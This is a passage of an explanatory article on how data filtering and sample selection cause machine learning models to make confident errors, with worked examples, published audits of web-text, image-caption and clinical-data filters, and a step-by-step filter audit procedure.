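# How selective attention and data filtering produce confident errors in machine learning systems

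## What a confident error is and how selection causes it

In machine learning, a confident error is a wrong output that a system assigns a high probability or states without reservation. A medical classifier makes one when it rates a scan 98% likely to be healthy and the patient has a tumour. A chatbot makes one when it gives the wrong year for a treaty without expressing any doubt. People often act on a confident output without the second look they tend to give a doubtful one, so a confident error can affect many later decisions before anyone notices it.

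Machine learning systems learn from examples. A classifier is trained on inputs (emails, photographs, patient records), each labelled with the right answer. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the labels. Language models learn in a similar way from text, where the right answer at each point is the next word or part of a word.

Training examples are nearly always a selection. Some cases are never recorded, and developers filter out records that look worthless, then sample from the rest. Statisticians call this *sample selection*. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) describes cases as arising from a true distribution, with some never reaching the learning algorithm. Most datasets are subsamples of a larger population, and *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) points out that few are random samples. The retention rate for a given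 kind of example is the probability that such an example survives filtering or sampling and reaches the training set. Certain differences in retention rates between kinds of examples cause confident errors.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers output a probability for each possible label, which is the model's confidence in that label. For yes-or-no questions, some researchers rescale it. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict whether a student will fail a course, and measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. On this scale, a prediction of 0.5 has no confidence, and predictions of 0.05 and 0.95 have the same high confidence in opposite answers. A language model can show confidence both in the probability it assigns to the words of its answer and in the wording itself,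 and the two may disagree.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, define calibration for a model that estimates the chance of an event such as a fraud or a wildfire. The event should occur in 30% of all the cases to which the model assigns 0.3, and the same must hold for every other value the model can produce. This definition depends on the distribution of cases, so a model can be well calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another.

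A well-calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence still gets about 100 wrong, so a single confident error does not show that calibration is poor. Selection causes a worse problem, where the model stays 90% confident on one kind of case but is right far less often. Calibration metrics average the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so a small group of such cases can have little effect on the result.

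### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) used terms from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, to classify the errors of predictive models. A known unknown is a case on which the model has low confidence, so its users can see that the answer may be wrong. An unknown unknown is a case the model gets wrong with high confidence, so its confidence gives users no warning. Galici and colleagues explain that the second "unknown" means the model does not have the correct label, and the first means that nothing in its output shows this.

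The usual ways of checking a model are good at finding known unknowns. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a person verifies a photograph if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat, but nobody checks it if the model is sure. Random checks include the cases the model is sure about, but they become very expensive when the cases being sought are rare. Attenberg and colleagues calculated the work involved for a firm that keeps advertisements away from web pages with hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of pages. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless, and those pages would include about 1,000 harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged as hateful.

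Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, traced such errors to the training data with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose that every dog in the training photographs is black and every cat is white or brown. Nose shape and whiskers also help distinguish the animals, but colour alone separates the training photographs perfectly, so the model may learn to rely only on colour. It would then classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence, because its training data contains no exception to the colour rule.

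They also created this situation with real pictures. They set aside half of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs for training, and from that half kept only the black dogs and the cats that were not black. They then took the test pictures that the model labelled "cat" with confidence above 0.65 and used a search algorithm to sort them into groups of similar pictures. Groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs contained many confident errors, while a group of white cats, which the training set did include, contained few. Because the researchers created the gap themselves, the experiment shows how selection can cause confident errors, but not how often this happens in practice.

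Galici and colleagues estimated how often confident errors occur in predictions from student records. They compared two kinds of model on six university courses and counted a prediction as confident if it was at least 0.25 from the midpoint. On the three courses that combined online preparation with classroom teaching, the neural networks produced more unknown unknowns than known unknowns. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached comparable accuracy but produced more known unknowns. The choice of model therefore also affects how often confident errors occur, and selection does not account for all of them. Even a small percentage can mean many people. In an online course with 15,394 students, a rate of 2% came to more than 300.

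*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) uses "unknown unknowns" differently, to mean examples that are missing from the training set, whether or not the model gets them wrong. The white dog fits both definitions. But many missing examples cause no error, so the definition from Attenberg and colleagues is the one that matters for confident errors.

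### Two senses of attention

In the everyday sense, a system attends to the examples it learned from and the features it relies on. The cat-and-dog classifier attends to colour in this sense, even if its design contains nothing called attention.

In the technical sense, attention is a calculation inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into small pieces, mostly words and parts of words. To update its information about one piece, it scores the other pieces for relevance, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, called attention weights, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information held at each piece. Suppose three pieces have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a fourth piece is added with a weight of 0.5, the first three weights fall to 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, although the scores for those pieces have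 not changed.

Data filtering removes examples before training, which changes what the model learns. Attention weights are computed for each input and change which parts of that input affect the answer, so they cannot restore an example that filtering removed.

### What a model learns from selected data

*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that whether a selection process accepts or rejects a case may depend on the input, the label or both. Dependence on the label does the most direct damage, and the size of that damage can be calculated with a short formula.

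The formula uses odds, the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one. A 60% chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, prove the result in a study of bias against groups of people, but the algebra does not depend on that subject:

learned odds = true odds × (retention rate of positives ÷ retention rate of negatives)

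The proof uses Bayes' theorem. Among the cases in the training set, the probability of a label y for an input x is P(kept | y) × P(y | x) ÷ P(kept | x). Dividing this expression for the positive label by the one for the negative label cancels P(kept | x) and leaves the odds before filtering, multiplied by the ratio of the retention rates. Favier and colleagues assume that, within a group, retention depends only on the label. If it also varies with the input, the formula still holds at each input, with the retention rates for that input.

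Suppose a dataset contains 100 irregular cases, records that do not fit the usual pattern, and 60 are positive and 40 negative. Because the positives look like data-entry mistakes, a filter keeps only 10% of them but 90% of the negatives, which leaves 6 positives and 36 negatives. The filter multiplies the true odds of a positive, 1.5, by the ratio of the retention rates, 1/9, so the learned odds are 1/6. A model trained on the filtered data learns that irregular cases are positive 14% of the time, so it labels a new one negative with 86% confidence, even though 60% of such cases are positive.

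The harm comes from the gap between the two retention rates. A much harsher filter that kept 10% of both positives and negatives would leave 6 and 4, and the model would still learn 60%, although from very few examples. The model's answer for this group changes to "negative" once positives survive at less than two-thirds the rate of negatives, because the unfiltered group has 1.5 positives for every negative. Collecting more data through the same filter does not help. Ten times as many irregular cases would leave 60 positives and 360 negatives, and the model would learn the same 14% from a sample that looks more trustworthy.

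The white dog is the limiting case of the formula, because the retention rate of dogs among white animals is zero. A model that uses only colour therefore learns odds of zero for "dog" when the animal is white, whatever the true odds are. A model that also used nose shape would have no training examples of white animals with a dog's nose, under either label. The data would not determine its answer for a white dog, which would depend on which features the training procedure happened to favour.

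Developers sometimes select by label on purpose. When the event of interest is rare, they may keep every positive case and only a random fraction of the negatives, which is called undersampling. Phelps and colleagues write π₀ for the fraction of negatives kept, and by the formula the learned odds then equal the true odds divided by π₀. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and developers keep one negative in 99. The model learns a probability of 50%. If γ is the learned probability, the true probability is γπ₀ ÷ (1 − γ + γπ₀), which turns the 50% back into 1%. This correction works only if the model has no other errors and somebody knows π₀. Developers who undersample know π₀ because they chose it, but when a quality filter (a rule or model that scores examples and keeps those above a threshold) selects the data, nobody has chosen the fraction of each label that is kept, and often nobody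 has measured it.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured the effect of undersampling using five public datasets. Liu undersampled only the training data and tested each model on unaltered cases. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency rose from 0.052 to 0.186. F1, a common score for how well a model finds the rare class, improved slightly, from 0.530 to 0.555, so a developer who watched only F1 would have thought undersampling had improved the model.

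Part of the damage may come from small training sets. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to a training set of only about 50 examples, because a balanced random subsample of that size did equally badly. But a balanced subsample has the same altered odds as an undersampled one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of the odds. The *adult* dataset is better evidence for the formula, because balancing it leaves roughly 3,000 training rows, by the study's counts, and the gap still grew from 0.022 to 0.123.

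### Selection that depends on the input alone

If a filter uses only the input, and the model gets everything the filter used, positives and negatives with the same input have the same retention rate. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so filtering doesn't change the odds. Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same.

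Selection may leave some regions of the input space with almost no data. In an example from Chung and colleagues, small companies are less likely to be included in a dataset, and a line fitted to those that are included matches the training data well but fails on small companies. They also cite a US census advisory report on groups that data collectors struggle to reach, such as homeless people and undocumented immigrants. Some members of these groups are missing from the data entirely.

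If a filter keeps a random 5% of the 100 irregular cases regardless of label, on average 3 positives and 2 negatives remain, which is the right proportion. But five cases are too few to estimate that proportion reliably. When the true share of positives is 60%, a random five contain more negatives than positives about 32% of the time, and all five have the same label about 9% of the time. A model can therefore be wrong about the group by chance, and its confidence in a region the filter has emptied depends largely on how training extends the pattern from other regions. More data from the same source help if the filter leaves some cases in a region, but not if it excludes the region entirely.

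It is easy to violate the condition that the model's inputs include everything the filter used. Galici and colleagues describe an imagined mathematics course whose past students mostly already knew the subject well. Those students skipped the videos and passed, so the model learned that little time on videos predicts success. When a struggling student also spent little time on the videos, the model predicted a pass with high confidence, the teachers did not step in, and the student failed. Prior knowledge was a feature rather than the label, but the model's data did not include it. Among students with the same viewing habits, those likely to pass were over-represented, so selection on prior knowledge acted like selection on the label.

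### Why a test set that passed the same filter hides the error

Developers normally hold back part of their data to test the finished model. If they split the data after filtering, the test cases have passed the same filter as the training cases. Suppose that in the invented example another 100 irregular cases arrive and go through the filter.

| Irregular cases in the test | Positive | Negative | Model's confidence in "negative" | Share that is negative |
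|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the same filter | 6 | 36 | 86% | 86% |
| Before any filter | 60 | 40 | 86% | 40% |

On the filtered test set, the model looks perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence is 86% and it is right 86% of the time. On irregular cases in actual use, its confidence is still 86% but it is right only 40% of the time. A larger test set or a new random split won't reveal this error if the cases still come from the filtered pool. Detecting it requires an unfiltered sample, which is drawn at random before any filter or decision, then labeled and kept for testing. Even then, the error is easy to overlook. If an unfiltered sample of 10,000 cases includes 100 irregular ones and the model gets 60 of those wrong, they add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate, so testers need to check the irregular cases separately.

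Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, examined the problem with simulated patients. They gave their model the true probabilities, so its calibration was perfect, and varied only which of 10,000 cases had a visible label. When they kept all the negatives and half of the positives, the calibration plot wrongly suggested that the model overestimated risk. They add that a model fitted to those selected cases could look well calibrated on them while underestimating real risk, as in the invented case. They inferred this rather than simulating it, but it follows directly from the formula. In the simulation, the model's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positives and of negatives that it classifies correctly, stayed at 0.75 throughout, so neither figure revealed the error.

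In the same simulations, selection by input instead distorted the measured accuracy, while the calibration plots stayed correct. The true accuracy was 0.75, but the measured accuracy was 0.63 when hard cases were more likely to have a visible label and 0.85 when easy cases were. Real test sets seem to lean towards easy cases. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that difficult and ambiguous items are relatively scarce in evaluation datasets, which would make models look more accurate than they are.

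### Where selection enters

- Filtering: a quality filter scores raw documents or records and drops those below a threshold.
- Cleaning: developers remove outliers, suspected label errors and examples that look redundant.
- Sampling: earlier decisions, such as whom to lend to or whom to test, determine which outcomes anyone records.
- Training: the procedure minimises an average error, in which rare cases count for little.
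- Rewarding: scoring rules can give a guess more credit than an admission of doubt.
- Reading the input: a transformer divides its attention weights among competing pieces of text, and what the model learned in training can override what the text contains.
- Testing: the test cases come through the same filters as the training cases.

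## Choosing a data filter and checking what it removes

Developers who train a language model on web text usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive is too large for anyone to read, so developers use quality filters to decide which documents to keep. A filter cannot directly check whether a document is accurate or useful, so it relies on features that can be measured with little computation, such as how many lines repeat. Some kinds of good document score worse on these measures than others and therefore have a lower retention rate. If the rate also differs by label, the selection formula predicts a shift in the model's answers.

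### The stages of a web-text filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text five filters keep from a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filters come from the pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, an open dataset for training language models.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
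| English rule, alone | Documents that a small classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule, alone | Documents without too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or word sequences | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule, alone | Documents with at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three rules and several similar ones | 13% |
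| DCLM-Baseline | What remains of RefinedWeb after deduplication and a learned quality classifier | 2.1% |

The first three percentages are for each rule applied alone to the whole sample. If the rules rejected text independently, about 6.4% would pass all three. RefinedWeb keeps 13% even with extra rules, so the rules must reject much of the same text. A page in Chinese, for example, fails both the English rule and the stop-word rule. The last stage also keeps only about a sixth of the text that reaches it.

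A learned quality classifier is trained on examples of good text, and the choice of examples determines what counts as quality. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) rebuilt a common classifier design in two versions. One was trained to distinguish Wikipedia pages from random web pages. The other took its good examples from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In a test on web documents that mention real people, the Wikipedia version removed 11% to 17% of the mentions, depending on the group the people belonged to, and the OpenWebText version removed 33% to 45%.

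### Filtering pairs of images and captions

Models that connect images with language learn from captioned pictures. The captions in web-scale datasets are mostly alt-text, the description a website attaches to an image for screen readers and search engines. Much of it is useless for training. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, where nearly 11% of the home-page images with alt-text had an uninformative description such as "blank".

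The usual filter for image-caption pairs uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained it so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The filter measures the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and keeps the pair if it is above a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets, sets the threshold to keep the top 30% of pairs. In the version that Hong and colleagues audited, the threshold was 0.243 and the filter cut 12.8 million pairs to 3.84 million.

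A low CLIP similarity between an image and its caption can mean that the caption is wrong, or that CLIP fails to recognise a correct one. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so an accurate caption in Polish may get a low score. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues detected English in 35.5% of the captions, and the filter kept 48% of those pairs. If it kept 30% of the whole sample, as intended, it kept only about 20% of the remaining pairs.

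Benchmark results may not show this loss. The thresholds for these datasets were chosen to improve results on particular tests, such as classifying photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. A filter can improve results on such a test while discarding kinds of images that the test does not contain.

### What audits have found missing

An audit compares the share of one group that passes a filter with the share of all other examples that pass. The pass-rate ratio is the first share divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means the filter keeps both at the same rate. For pairs without an English caption, the figures above give 0.20 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.42.

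Hong and colleagues also used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the gender and age of people in about 11,000 images that contained a single face. There were 42.1% more images labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after it, so images labelled female passed at about 0.87 times the rate of images labelled male. A second method used CLIP embeddings to match the images with a database of people who had stated their gender, and its counts give a ratio of 0.90. Hong and colleagues call this pattern *exclusion amplification*, because the group that starts with fewer images also loses a larger share of them. Among people who appeared to be under 20, the pattern disadvantaged males instead, because images labelled female were both more common and more likely to pass.

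Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. However, a keyword doesn't reliably show what a caption is about. The researchers read captions containing "black" or "white", found that most described clothes, and dropped both words from the analysis.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. It compares African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. The researchers used a classifier to identify web documents in each variety, then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on them. Thirteen of the filters gave African American Language lower scores on average. These were scores rather than pass rates, so we can't tell from them how many documents a particular threshold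 would remove.

Their counts for another web dataset, C4, do allow that calculation. C4 exists in two versions, one of which omits pages that contain words on a block list. The classifier assigned 447,032 of about 395 million documents to African American Language in the version without the block list, and 280,604 of about 365 million in the version with it. About 63% of these documents therefore passed the block list, compared with 92% of all others, a pass-rate ratio of 0.68.

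But many of the documents may not have been in African American Language. Three native speakers read texts that the classifier had selected from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a quality filter ought to reject, so part of the measured gap may be unrelated to dialect.

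Hong, Deas, Stranisci and their co-authors all measured how filtering changed the data, but none of them trained a model on the filtered data. They show that some groups have fewer examples after filtering, which could leave a model with too little evidence about them. They didn't measure whether, within a group, examples with one answer survive more often than examples with another, which would shift the odds a model learns.

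In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on filtered data from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The models used seven vital signs from each of the first 24 hours of an admission to predict whether a patient would die in hospital and whether the patient would spend more than three days in intensive care. The researchers applied each filter separately and compared the model's accuracy and F1 with those of a model trained on unfiltered records.

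Some of Subedar and colleagues' filters delete only impossible measurements. The raw data contain heart rates of up to 9,999,999 beats per minute. A rule that accepts values from 1 to 600 removed 507 of about 1.16 million measurements and reduced the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4, while the median stayed at 86. The researchers set the upper limit at 600 because the heart can reach about 500 beats per minute during ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of its rhythm. A limit based on typical heart rates would have removed measurements from some of the patients in greatest danger.

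Other filters delete a patient's entire record if it has gaps. One rejects any record in which at least 10% of the hourly values are missing or zero. Gaps in monitoring can occur because a patient is in surgery or having a scan, and they are probably related to how ill the patient is. Such a filter may therefore select on the outcome the model has to predict.

Subedar and colleagues report that these record-level filters had a large effect on mortality prediction, but they contradict themselves about its direction. They write in one passage that the filters blur the difference between patients who died and patients who survived, which makes prediction worse. They write in another that the 10% rule pushes the two groups apart and makes prediction artificially easier. The results are evidence that filtering can change a model's errors, but don't settle whether it causes more or fewer of them.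 The researchers also didn't measure the model's confidence, so we can't tell whether its errors were confident.

Their method for detecting a harmful filter is still useful. They calculate the average vital signs of each outcome group before and after filtering, and treat a shift in only one group as a warning. They also use McNemar's test, which compares the number of patients that only the first model classifies correctly with the number that only the second does. They treat a p-value below 0.0001 as a sign that the filter has changed the prediction problem. But with roughly 46,000 admissions, a small difference could produce such a p-value, so a developer should also look at the size of the change.

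### Removing toxic text

Developers often remove abusive or sexual text so that a model will not imitate it. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested five such filters, two word lists and three classifiers, on Common Crawl sentences that mention real people, whom they grouped by gender and by Western or post-colonial background. No filter removed more than 4.2% of the mentions of any group, but all or nearly all of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. A classifier called profanity-check removed 0.89% of the mentions of Western women and 0.21% of those of Western men.

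The removal rate for women is four times as high, yet the pass-rate ratio is 0.99, because almost everything passes. The filter therefore changes little for the group as a whole, but the losses can be concentrated in one topic. Among Western women, the occupation with the most removed mentions was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. An audit should therefore examine topics within each group, even when the filter removes very little.

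The filters also differ in what they flag as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that one classifier flagged. The phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for one list of hate terms. Quality classifiers cannot replace toxicity filters, because toxic text can resemble their examples of good writing. The classifier based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones.

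Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data can also make a model worse at classifying toxicity, as Longpre and colleagues (2024) found in an experiment cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier. The selection formula suggests one way this might happen. In an invented example, a phrase appears in 50 abusive sentences and 50 harmless ones. If a filter keeps 5 of the abusive sentences and 45 of the harmless ones, the harmless share rises from 50% to 90%, so the phrase looks more harmless than it is.

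Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Mohri and colleagues, argue that toxic text also helps with the later stages of training, because a model trained on it represents toxicity more clearly and developers can then suppress it more easily. Developers can also detect toxic text without removing it and use that information later in development, as the team behind Meta's Llama 3 did, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of technical reports.

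### The dispute over whether to filter at all

If every filter discards something useful, developers with enough computing power might do better without one. Mohri and colleagues tested this by looking for the best model that each dataset could produce, regardless of how much computing it took. They varied the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training steps, and trained for many epochs, or complete passes through the data. Because they could not train on all of Common Crawl, they drew random samples and applied the filters to each one, which kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered datasets realistic.

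Their main measure was loss, the average negative log probability that a model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. They measured it on C4, on a collection of educational web pages, and on a collection of synthetic texts.

A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and looked unlikely ever to catch up. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version once they had trained long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so its worse result could have been due to the small dataset. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased that filtered dataset to 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered text still did better.

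The researchers also deliberately added junk, using documents made of random letter strings in one experiment and real web pages with the words in random order in another. Both additions hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. With 330 million parameters, the shuffled pages improved the result after about 11 billion training tokens, except where they outnumbered the original text eight to one. The model trained on that mix was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about France still places "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

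Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk separately from good text, whereas a small one has to use the same limited capacity for both. They prove this for a simple linear model in which the different kinds of input can be told apart completely. The model fits every kind as well as possible if it has enough capacity, but otherwise loses accuracy on some of them.

This explanation does not cover false statements that look like true ones. The researchers point out that a model will presumably learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. To derive a condition for when filtering helps, they use a simplified model that answers by a vote among training examples, giving more weight to those similar to the question. The selection formula applies to this vote, with correct and wrong answers as the two labels, so filtering helps if it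 removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the correct ones.

In a hypothetical case where 90% of the weighted vote is for the correct answer, a filter that keeps half of the correct examples and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the probability of the correct answer to 95%. A filter that keeps 20% of the correct examples and 40% of the wrong ones lowers it to 82%. This could happen on a subject where most of the accurate information is in badly written forum posts, even if the same filter improves the data on most other subjects.

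Mohri and colleagues argue that Common Crawl contains few harmful falsehoods. They searched it for text related to questions from a standard exam-style benchmark and used a language model to judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the answer and 0.23 refuted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.00. The search covered only a few subjects, chosen because their rare keywords are easy to search for, so it reveals little about popular misconceptions or disputed facts.

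*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to filtering. It found that, with changes to the training procedure, up to ten epochs on a heavily filtered dataset could produce a better model than one epoch on the original dataset, which was ten times larger. This held across very different computing budgets. The two studies are compatible, because Fang and colleagues trained on the larger dataset for only one epoch, while Mohri and colleagues trained on unfiltered data for as many epochs as needed. Mohri and colleagues also found that unfiltered text was the worst choice when computing power was scarce.

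Even the largest developers are short of computing power by this standard. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to work better than training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite an estimate for, and ten times the size they cite as a forecast for 2030.

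The estimate is also a long extrapolation, because the largest sample had 10 billion tokens and the full collection is 24,000 times bigger. The amount of training required grew quickly with sample size. With a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text after about one epoch on the smallest sample, three on a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten on the largest. A small sample also contains fewer duplicates than the full collection, and the text dates from before 2023, when the web had less AI-generated writing.

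The evidence for filtering is stronger for image-text models. CLIP and similar models use contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of paired images and captions together and pushes other combinations apart. A caption paired with the wrong image therefore acts as a wrong label. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) cites the DataComp finding that a selected 30% of the data produced a better model than the full set, and proves that filtering helps in a simplified linear setting.

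In their setting, a fraction η of the n pairs match and the rest have a caption drawn at random. A teacher model learns from half of the data and scores the pairs in the other half, and a second model learns from the pairs with high scores. Without filtering, the error is proportional to 1/(η√n). With a well-chosen threshold, it is at most proportional to 1/√(ηn), and when η is very small it no longer depends on η. If a quarter of the pairs match, filtering reduces the factor in front of 1/√n from 4 to 2, ignoring constants. Without a filter, a developer would need four times as many pairs to reach the same error.

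The proof assumes that bad captions are random, so that wrong pairs tend to score lower than correct ones. It does not cover accurate captions that score low because the teacher model has never learned their language. Pareek and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can make a dataset's biases worse by favouring some subpopulations.

Filtering will probably improve average performance for most developers, but these experiments provide little evidence about confident errors on rare cases. Loss penalises a model heavily for giving the correct token a very low probability, but an average over ordinary text gives rare subjects very little weight. Developers who use a filter have to examine its effect on those subjects themselves.

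### A worked audit: the construction-site pose filter

*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) describes such an audit for robots that work on solar-construction sites. The robots must detect workers in "low poses", meaning kneeling, squatting or bending deeply. Labelling months of video by hand would be expensive, so an automatic pipeline prepares the training data. A detector draws a box around each person, and a pose estimator predicts where the joints are and how uncertain each prediction is. The quality filter keeps a person if the detector's confidence is at least 0.5 and the average joint uncertainty is at most 150 millimetres.

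After filtering and the removal of near-duplicates, the dataset contained 3,762 people, 84 of them (2.2%) in low poses. Workers may rarely kneel on camera, or the filter may reject kneeling workers more often because the joints of a folded or partly hidden body are harder to locate. Collecting more video would not correct a bias in the filter.

The researchers first used the pipeline's own pose labels to classify the people it had rejected, which gave a pass-rate ratio of 0.32 for low poses. But the pipeline works out pose from the estimated joints, and it had rejected most of these people because those estimates were uncertain. Errors in the joints could make a standing person appear to be crouching. When the researchers added a comparable amount of noise to the joints of poses they trusted, the pipeline labelled a similar share of them as low poses. The researchers excluded the 0.32 ratio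 from their evidence because noise alone could explain it.

They then identified low poses in four other ways.

| Check | What it relies on | Pass-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Box shape | Width of the person's box relative to its height | 0.26 |
| Vertical body span | Height of the estimated skeleton relative to body size | 0.43–0.47 |
| Image appearance | A classifier applied to the cropped photograph | 0.50 |
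| Scene-based alignment | Estimated joints, with the upward direction taken from the surroundings | 0.66 |

The last check addresses another flaw in the pipeline, which assumes that a line from a person's ankles to the pelvis points upwards. This assumption works for someone standing but can fail badly for someone kneeling.

All four ratios are below 1, so the filter probably rejects low poses more often, but how much more often is much less certain. If the ratio of 0.66 applied to the 84 low poses in the final dataset, low poses would have made up about 3.3% of the data before filtering. With the ratio of 0.26, they would have made up about 8.1%. These estimates are rough because each check defines a low pose differently and removing near-duplicates also changed the counts.

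Each check has weaknesses. A wide box may mean that a worker is kneeling, or that a stack of panels hides the legs of someone standing. Two of the checks still rely partly on the uncertain joints. The image classifier performed well on held-out recordings, but the researchers haven't verified its accuracy on rejected people, who are often harder to see. Nobody has yet labelled a sample of accepted and rejected people by hand, which would be the most direct test.

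The filter's limit on joint uncertainty is probably responsible for the gap in rejection rates. In their audit, Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when they allowed more uncertainty in the joints, while changing the required detector confidence made much less difference.

All of these figures leave out people the detector never found. In a separate experiment, the researchers placed simulated people in 200 construction scenes and tested a different detector, which they had trained on a public dataset. The share of people it found fell by about 17 percentage points when the researchers changed the poses from standing to ones from their library. In a subset of 130 people, a gap of 18 to 25 points remained after they matched the heights of the boxes. These failures suggest that some people in low poses go undetected and so never reach the filter. They are not evidence that the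 filter harms a trained model, because this detector was not trained on the filtered data.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend separate criteria for box labels and pose labels. A person detector learns from the box and does not need the joints, so a kneeling worker with an accurate box and unreliable joints is still a useful example. The pipeline should keep that box for training the detector and exclude the pose from the data for tasks that require poses. The box needs its own quality check, because detectors also draw boxes around things that are not people. The researchers have not yet tested whether this change improves the detector.

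### How to audit a filter

1. Before applying any filter, draw an unfiltered sample and set it aside for testing. Save the examples that each stage rejects, or a random sample of them, together with their scores and the rule that rejected them.

2. Write down which groups the filter might mistake for poor data. Include rare groups where an error would be costly, such as kneeling workers or patients with interrupted monitoring.

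3. Find a way to identify each group that does not depend on the measurements the filter uses. If every available method has weaknesses, use several whose weaknesses differ.

4. Calculate the pass-rate ratio for each group at each stage, with a confidence interval. Where examples come in clusters, such as frames from one video, resample whole clusters to obtain the interval, because neighbouring frames are not independent evidence.

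5. Run a noise control. Take examples whose group is known, degrade them until they resemble the rejected ones, and identify their groups again. If many of them change group, do not rely on that method for rejected examples.

6. Label random samples from both sides of the filter by hand, without telling the reviewers which side an example came from. Suppose, in an invented case, that a filter keeps 8,000 of 10,000 people, and reviewers find kneeling workers in 2% of the kept sample and 10% of the rejected sample. That implies 160 kneeling workers kept and 200 rejected, a pass rate of 44%. The pass rate for everyone else is 81%, so the ratio is 0.55. A sample from the kept side alone would have shown only that kneeling workers were rare.

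7. Within each group, compare the pass rates of examples with different labels. Two groups can have the same overall pass rate while the filter removes mostly positive cases from one of them.

8. If a gap appears, find the rule that causes it and check whether the training task needs that rule. Loosen it or apply it only to the labels it concerns, then train one model on the old selection and one on the new. Compare their errors and their confidence for each group on the unfiltered sample, adding further cases from any group that has too few there to give a reliable result.

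## Removing outliers, suspected label errors and redundant examples

After filtering, developers usually delete outliers (values far from the rest), examples whose labels look wrong, and examples that seem to add nothing new. Many automatic methods train a model on the data and score each example by how well the model predicts its label. A rare but correct example can score as badly as a mislabeled one, because the data contains few similar examples with the same label.

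### Why a rare example looks like a mistake

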